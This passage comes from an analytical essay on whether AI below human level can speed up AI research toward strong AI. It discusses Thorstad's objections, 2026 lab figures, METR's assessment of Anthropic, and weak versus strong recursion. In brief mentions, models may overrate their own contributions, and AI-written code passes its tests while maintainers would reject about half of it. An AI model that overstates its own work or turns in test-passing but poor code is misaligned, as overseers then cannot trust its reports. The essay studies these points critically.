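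This possibility weakens the case for self-improvement as a way to build strong AI more than any of the estimates above do. The returns condition concerns the speed of AI research, whereas strong AI has to match people across all intellectual work. A system could meet the condition by a wide margin and still be very good at programming but little else. But it might also discover a way for AI to learn much more from each example, which would help in almost every field. Nobody knows how often progress in a narrow area leads to such discoveries.

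#### Paying for more chips

The calculations so far keep the number of chips fixed, but a successful company would buy more. More capable AI brings in more revenue, which the company can spend on chips and data for the next system. This is a version of the loop between output and invention in Roodman's model. Cunningham and colleagues show that this loop could sustain an acceleration even where better software alone could not, because it supplies the chips and data that the software loop runs short of.

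But the economic loop is slower, because factories and power stations take years to build. It also depends on people outside the laboratories. Local opposition helped cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. AI companies now depend heavily on investors as well as revenue, so the loop could weaken if investors lost confidence, even while the AI kept improving.

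### Thorstad's case and the reply

One of Thorstad's main reasons for doubting that growth could keep accelerating is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a deep pond without restocking it. The first fish caught are near the surface and easy to fool, while those that remain are deeper and more cautious. In the 1950s, for example, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research, but by the 2000s they approved fewer than one. AI systems doing research would face the same difficulty, because the remaining problems are harder regardless of who works on them.

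The models above already include this effect as β. It makes acceleration harder but does not rule it out, as another of Thorstad's examples shows. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, although each researcher achieved only an eighteenth as much by the end. Research effort must therefore have grown about eighteenfold. That is just over four doublings, compared with more than twenty for transistors, so the returns were about 5 when calculated the way Eth and Davidson calculate returns to software. Progress on chips would have accelerated enormously if every doubling of transistors had also doubled the research effort, but this did not happen because better chips could not do the research themselves.

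Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks is harder to answer. He notes that if nine-tenths of the steps in a process can be made faster and the rest cannot, the whole process can become at most ten times as fast. This is the small model with f = 0.9. To escape the limit, AI has to speed up every important part of the work, including experiments and the supply of chips. The problem is worse for hardware because the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, chips overheat if too much power goes through them, and new factories cost billions of dollars. Software can improve without new factories, but only as far as existing chips allow.

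He also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources behind it. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, yet few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, weather forecasting and several other tasks, exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in performance.

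The comparison depends on the scale. Chess and Go use Elo ratings, in which each extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. The returns condition does not depend on the choice of scale, because it requires only that research speed up by a larger percentage than the next improvement has become harder. Still, Thorstad is right that nobody should infer an intelligence explosion from faster chips alone.

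Thorstad also rejects Chalmers's evidence for the proportionality thesis, which is a comparison between Turing and an average person. He rejects it because the comparison comes from the beginning of computing, before anybody had used up the easy ideas. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers.

*Rebooting the Singularity*, by Tom Davidson and a co-author, replies to recent sceptics such as Thorstad. It distinguishes a weak version of the singularity hypothesis from a strong one and argues that the weak version is much easier to defend. The weak version is also nearly as worrying for AI safety. The paper then defends the strong version with evidence about growth in machine learning and a new mathematical model of when strong growth would occur.

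The disagreement is partly about how much growth is required. Thorstad argues against the claim that growth will continue until machines are as far beyond people as people are beyond mice. *Rebooting the Singularity* starts from the more modest idea of a period of rapid progress once AI can contribute to AI research. Estimates like Eth and Davidson's are the kind of evidence Thorstad asks for, and they make such a period plausible. But they come from a limited stretch of past research, and many are close to 1, so they give little reason to expect the acceleration to continue through many more orders of magnitude.

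The distance to strong AI may be much shorter. Thorstad assumes for the sake of argument that AI will come close to human intelligence, and most of his objections concern what happens afterwards. He also accepts that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". If strong AI is that close, partly automated research could reach it even if his objections to an intelligence explosion are entirely right.

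## What AI laboratories have measured

AI that still needs human direction can help build strong AI only if it speeds up AI research. AI companies published many figures on this in 2026. The figures measure at least four different things: how much of a company's code AI writes, how much of its research AI leads, how well AI performs set tasks, and how fast the company's models are improving. People often quote them as if they all measured the same thing.

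Suppose people used to spend three hours of a ten-hour project writing code, and AI now writes all the code instantly. AI's share of the code is 100%, but the project still takes seven hours and people still lead all of it. If the laboratory has to wait for chips to run the finished code, its models may improve no sooner than before.

The pace of improvement matters most for bootstrapping. The argument rwallace made against AI below human level depends on the premise that a less capable program's help is worthless. That premise is false if models less capable than their makers are speeding up the development of better models.

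### Eight times as much code

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its software in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Alphabet reported in 2026 that AI generates half of Google's new code.

When AI writes 80% of the code, programmers don't necessarily get five times as much done, because they still have to decide what the code should do and often have to check it. Some of it may also be code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand. The share of code written by AI can't rise above 100%, so it will soon stop reflecting further improvement.

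The amount of code is more informative. Anthropic says its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. In a July note, Thomas Kwa of METR (2026) estimated how this might affect a researcher's total output. He assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that extra code can partly make up for less of their other work. In a standard economic model, output is then multiplied by 8^0.5, or 2.83, where the exponent is the share of time spent coding. Varying how well code can replace other work gives 2.75 to 2.91. If AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, the range is 2.33 to 2.66.

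These figures assume that a line of new code is worth as much as a line of old code. Kwa points out that AI may write longer programs. If the same job now takes twice as many lines, the real increase in code is fourfold and the researcher's output only doubles. If it takes three times as many, output rises by a factor of about 1.6.

Code can also pass its tests and still be poor. A March 2026 entry in METR's *Notes* reports that the software's maintainers would reject about half of the test-passing solutions that recent AI agents wrote for SWE-bench Verified. Anthropic counts only code that it has merged, which reduces this problem, but a company that merges eight times as much code may not check it as carefully.

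An estimate for one researcher, even if correct, would not apply to the whole company. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos, which describes the model's abilities and risks, put the effect on the company's research as a whole "well short of" a doubling. Kwa's figure could still be right, because research also depends on computing power. Unless most of the extra code is useless, though, the company is getting valuable work from a program it does not trust to work alone.

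### Interns, and work that AI leads

Anthropic also estimates how much of its AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it put the share at 26% in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic notes that its own models made the ratings. Models could easily overrate the kind of work they produce.

If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would run 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could be larger, since Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, if people mostly hand over work that was never delaying them.

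The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation that Claude will lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and that research will plausibly be close to full automation by the end of that year. The extrapolation is based on six months of data, which is very little for such a forecast. People are likely to hand over the easiest quarter of the work first, and the last few per cent may include the decisions that are hardest for AI.

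On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI uses this term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the research priorities. Help Net Security reported that people still had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully.

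An intern is less capable than the people who supervise it, so this almost directly tests the premise that help from a less capable system is worthless. The value of the help depends on how often the intern succeeds and how much supervision it needs. Suppose a task would take a researcher three days, and explaining it to the intern and checking the result takes one. If the intern succeeds on half its attempts, the researcher spends an average of two days per success and saves one. If it succeeds on a quarter of them, the researcher spends an average of four days and would have been faster working alone.

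In a company post quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*, OpenAI says that "Fully autonomous RSI [recursive self-improvement] is not happening today". The company hopes to have an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, strongly expects the current pace of progress to lead to recursive self-improvement, as Kumari reports in *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement*.

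OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) includes evaluations for judging whether the company's models have reached a "High" level of self-improvement capability. Such a rating describes what a model can do in tests. Whether the laboratory is progressing faster also depends on how much its researchers use the model and what else limits their work.

#### Two projects without a researcher's judgement

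In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from unpublished work for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and left them to do the research. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected the results of both projects. The outcome was similar when the team repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol.

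Two projects are too few to estimate a failure rate, and people who have already answered a question themselves may judge other answers too harshly. But the results fit the idea that research is harder to automate than programming, because an agent that can write and run experiments may still be bad at choosing which ones are worth doing.

The failures support part of rwallace's argument, because a program that cannot finish a research project alone is unlikely to design its successor alone. But the same engineering might have saved weeks of work if a researcher had chosen the experiments and stopped the bad ones early.

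### Why staff report much larger gains

Anthropic's employees report productivity gains much larger than any estimate of the company's overall speedup. In informal Slack polls, users of its most capable internal model said it made them about twelve times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express. A few months earlier, staff using Claude Mythos 5 had reported about half that figure.

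Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence, partly because people had put little effort into them. In its May review, METR (2026) had already criticised a survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, framing and coarse questions, and pointed to its earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to questions like these.

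Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* raises similar doubts about an earlier fourfold figure. It asks Anthropic to publish the question employees were asked and how long they spent answering it. The wording could matter a great deal, because an employee might take "productive" to mean how many tasks they finish, including many they would once have skipped as hardly worth doing.

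Even if the twelvefold figure is accurate, the company's overall pace could have changed much less. Suppose 55% of a project's time goes to work that AI makes twelve times as fast, and the other 45% goes to waiting for experiments. The whole project then runs only about twice as fast. These proportions are illustrative, since nobody has published the real ones, but the example shows why a laboratory's pace is better evidence than its employees' impressions.

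### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence on pace comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and saw much more than the company publishes. The material included:

- test scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks and the amount that agents spent on them;
- records of improvements in algorithms, training and the use of chips;
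- figures on staff numbers, training computing, code and spending on AI agents;
- internal surveys, and documents on research that AI had done autonomously.

They also interviewed about fifteen key employees. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information that it considered too sensitive.

METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast, and members of the team disagreed about the estimate.

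The main public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before.

Including unreleased models noticeably changes this result. Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October, and anyone outside the company would have missed them. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, which did not include the newest models, had given a figure of 1.7. As thezvi observes, someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump with Mythos and otherwise no change in the rate.

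The choice of models and methods matters too, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026):

| What METR estimated | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
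| Overall judgement about Anthropic | About 2 times (1.3 or 3 would be no surprise) |

The difference between 1.9 and 1.4 may mean that the index understates how good Anthropic's earlier models were, or that Anthropic tunes its models to tests less than other companies do. Because the result is a ratio, unusually slow progress in the earlier period would raise it. In an invented example, if Anthropic's scores rose by 10 points a year before October 2025 and 19 points a year afterwards, the ratio is 1.9. If 13.5 points a year would have been normal for the earlier period, the same recent progress is only 1.4 times as fast as normal. METR lists an unusually low early growth rate as one reason why it may have overestimated the acceleration.

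The index also consists mainly of tasks with easily checked answers, so scores may rise faster than the ability to choose research questions or judge a long project. METR warns of this too. But it saw signs that some growth rates had recently risen further, and the index has sometimes understated growth in the models' real-world effects.

#### How much of this comes from AI?

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the present acceleration, perhaps about 80%. It is much less confident in this explanation for late 2025, when it thinks other causes probably played a large part. People at Anthropic told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting researchers, although there were signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

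If AI accounts for 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9, it alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times what it was. That is less than a doubling, but still a very large effect for systems that mostly assist people. Even if AI accounted for only a quarter of the rise, it would have raised the pace by over 20%, and rwallace's premise would still be false.

The evidence for the 80% figure is much harder to assess than the evidence for the rise in scores. METR could not compare Anthropic with an equivalent company working without AI, so it had to infer the cause from records, interviews and the lack of a convincing alternative explanation. Much of the material it relied on is secret.

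#### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say how far they depended on the missing material. METR admits that the public has to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal.

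Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He thought that revealing exactly what was driving the speed-up would help other developers speed up too. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave outsiders unable to check the most important step in the argument. METR accepts no payment for its assessments, though it gets free use of the companies' models and could not have done this one without Anthropic's cooperation.

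McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions. He found it hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. He also mentioned METR's finding that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own.

#### When is it a doubling?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for managing dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". The LessWrong post *AI hallucinating misleading information* quotes the standard as "a doubling over pre-AI-assisted rates of progress".

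In its August risk report, Anthropic described its research as significantly faster because of AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version of the report, which METR read. Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the overall speed-up exceeded two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

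METR thought Anthropic's public report "overall understates" the acceleration of AI development, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that Anthropic's July models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

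In September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 reported a speed-up of at least 1.5, according to thezvi, but Anthropic still did not consider its threshold met. Shortly before METR's report, Anthropic disclosed in an amended filing for its planned share offering that it "may imminently meet" the definition. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom thezvi quotes, thinks Anthropic had already met it.

METR's estimate of about two does not settle this. It is too high for Anthropic's purposes in that it includes progress with other causes, which the threshold leaves out. But METR's earlier period runs to October 2025, when researchers were already using AI. Progress without any AI help would probably have been slower than METR's baseline, which makes the estimate too low. For bootstrapping, the difference between 1.8 and 2.2 hardly matters, because either figure would mean that AI below human level is already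 useful.

### Whether computing explains the gains

Some critics of METR's report think Anthropic's models are improving because the company spends so much on chips. METR replies that it is confident the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. A laboratory that tripled its training compute every year would expect steady progress, so constant tripling would not explain why progress became twice as fast.

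Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy who now works at OpenAI, objects that companies also need computing to run their finished models, not just to train them. At Anthropic these models write software, design experiments, produce training data and analyse results. Ball says every leading laboratory has enormously increased this kind of computing since METR's baseline period.

He is right that the company could not have had this help for free. But much of this computing runs the AI that does the work, so it is part of how AI speeds up research, not a rival explanation. The same chips could not have done that work in 2022, when no model was good enough. Buying chips to run more experiments is different, because researchers could learn more from extra experiments even without AI's help.

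The objection matters more for future progress. If AI research speeds up only while a company keeps buying chips to run more AI workers, the acceleration comes from the slower economic loop. It could continue for years, but it would not be a program improving itself with the resources it already has. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing that would stop progress in the next twelve months. But its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment, and it was not confident in this conclusion.

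### Naam's case that the loop is too weak

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, accepts that AI is already helping to improve itself but doubts that this will lead to runaway growth. From the best data he could find, he estimates that the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues used figures that suggest a gap of less than a factor of two, though they think the real gap is probably larger.

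Naam saw no sign of runaway progress. He argued that real AI research is harder than the tests suggest, that impressive AI figures bring sharply diminishing returns, and that laboratories need exponentially more resources to keep progressing at the same pace. He acknowledged that he could be wrong and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

He published this on 27 September 2026, before METR reported on Anthropic's unreleased models. METR's results seriously challenge the view that the rate of progress has not risen, at least at one company. They challenge his claim about the strength of the loop much less. A laboratory whose pace doubles and then holds steady has sped up only once, and one year of data is not enough to tell whether this is a limited speedup or the start of runaway growth.

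Naam also suggests that laboratories may need better AI just to maintain their pace. If so, AI could be helping a lot even when the rate of progress is steady. For example, if research problems became 40% harder in a year and AI made researchers 40% more productive, progress would continue at the same rate, but without AI the rate would have fallen by 29%. Naam's argument is therefore evidence against an intelligence explosion, but it gives no reason to think that help from weaker systems is worthless.

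### Weak and strong recursion

Ball thinks people have exaggerated what METR's results mean because they confuse two processes. In weak recursion, a technology is an important input in making more and better versions of itself. Metalworkers used iron to make more iron, and railways carried the equipment for laying more track. In strong recursion, a technology plans and develops its successor autonomously. Ball says that, as far as anyone knows, this has never happened. Even people do not do it, since they pass on better knowledge and tools to their children but do not design better brains for them.

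He considers METR's report good evidence of weak recursion but sees almost no evidence of strong recursion. The report concerns "well-specified tasks", and he suspects that people usually specify these tasks, guided by objectives that managers have chosen. OpenAI's description of its intern supports his suspicion, because people still set the company's research priorities.

Ball was giving his own views, not OpenAI's, but the restrictions he argues against would affect his employer. He wants people to stay in control of AI development and supports having outside evaluators inside the largest companies. He opposes banning the use of AI to improve AI, and a ban would be harder to justify if most of that use is only weak recursion.

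Ball thinks even weak recursion could make AI progress faster over the next year than ever before. METR made a related point in its May review, when it criticised Anthropic for overlooking that research might accelerate substantially before AI had fully automated it.

Weak recursion also covers a wide range. At one end, a researcher uses AI to correct a line of code. At the other, AI could choose a project, design the experiments, train the model and ask a person only for permission to continue. That would be nearly a complete automated laboratory, but it is still weak recursion if the person's decision matters. The rise in the share of research that Claude leads is some evidence of movement towards this end of the range.

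Weak recursion is enough for people to bootstrap their way to strong AI. Engineers can use one model to build the next a little sooner and supply any judgement both models lack, as programmers do with compilers. No laboratory has reported strong recursion in a system below human level, but engineers would need it only if they wanted a program to become strong AI without their help.
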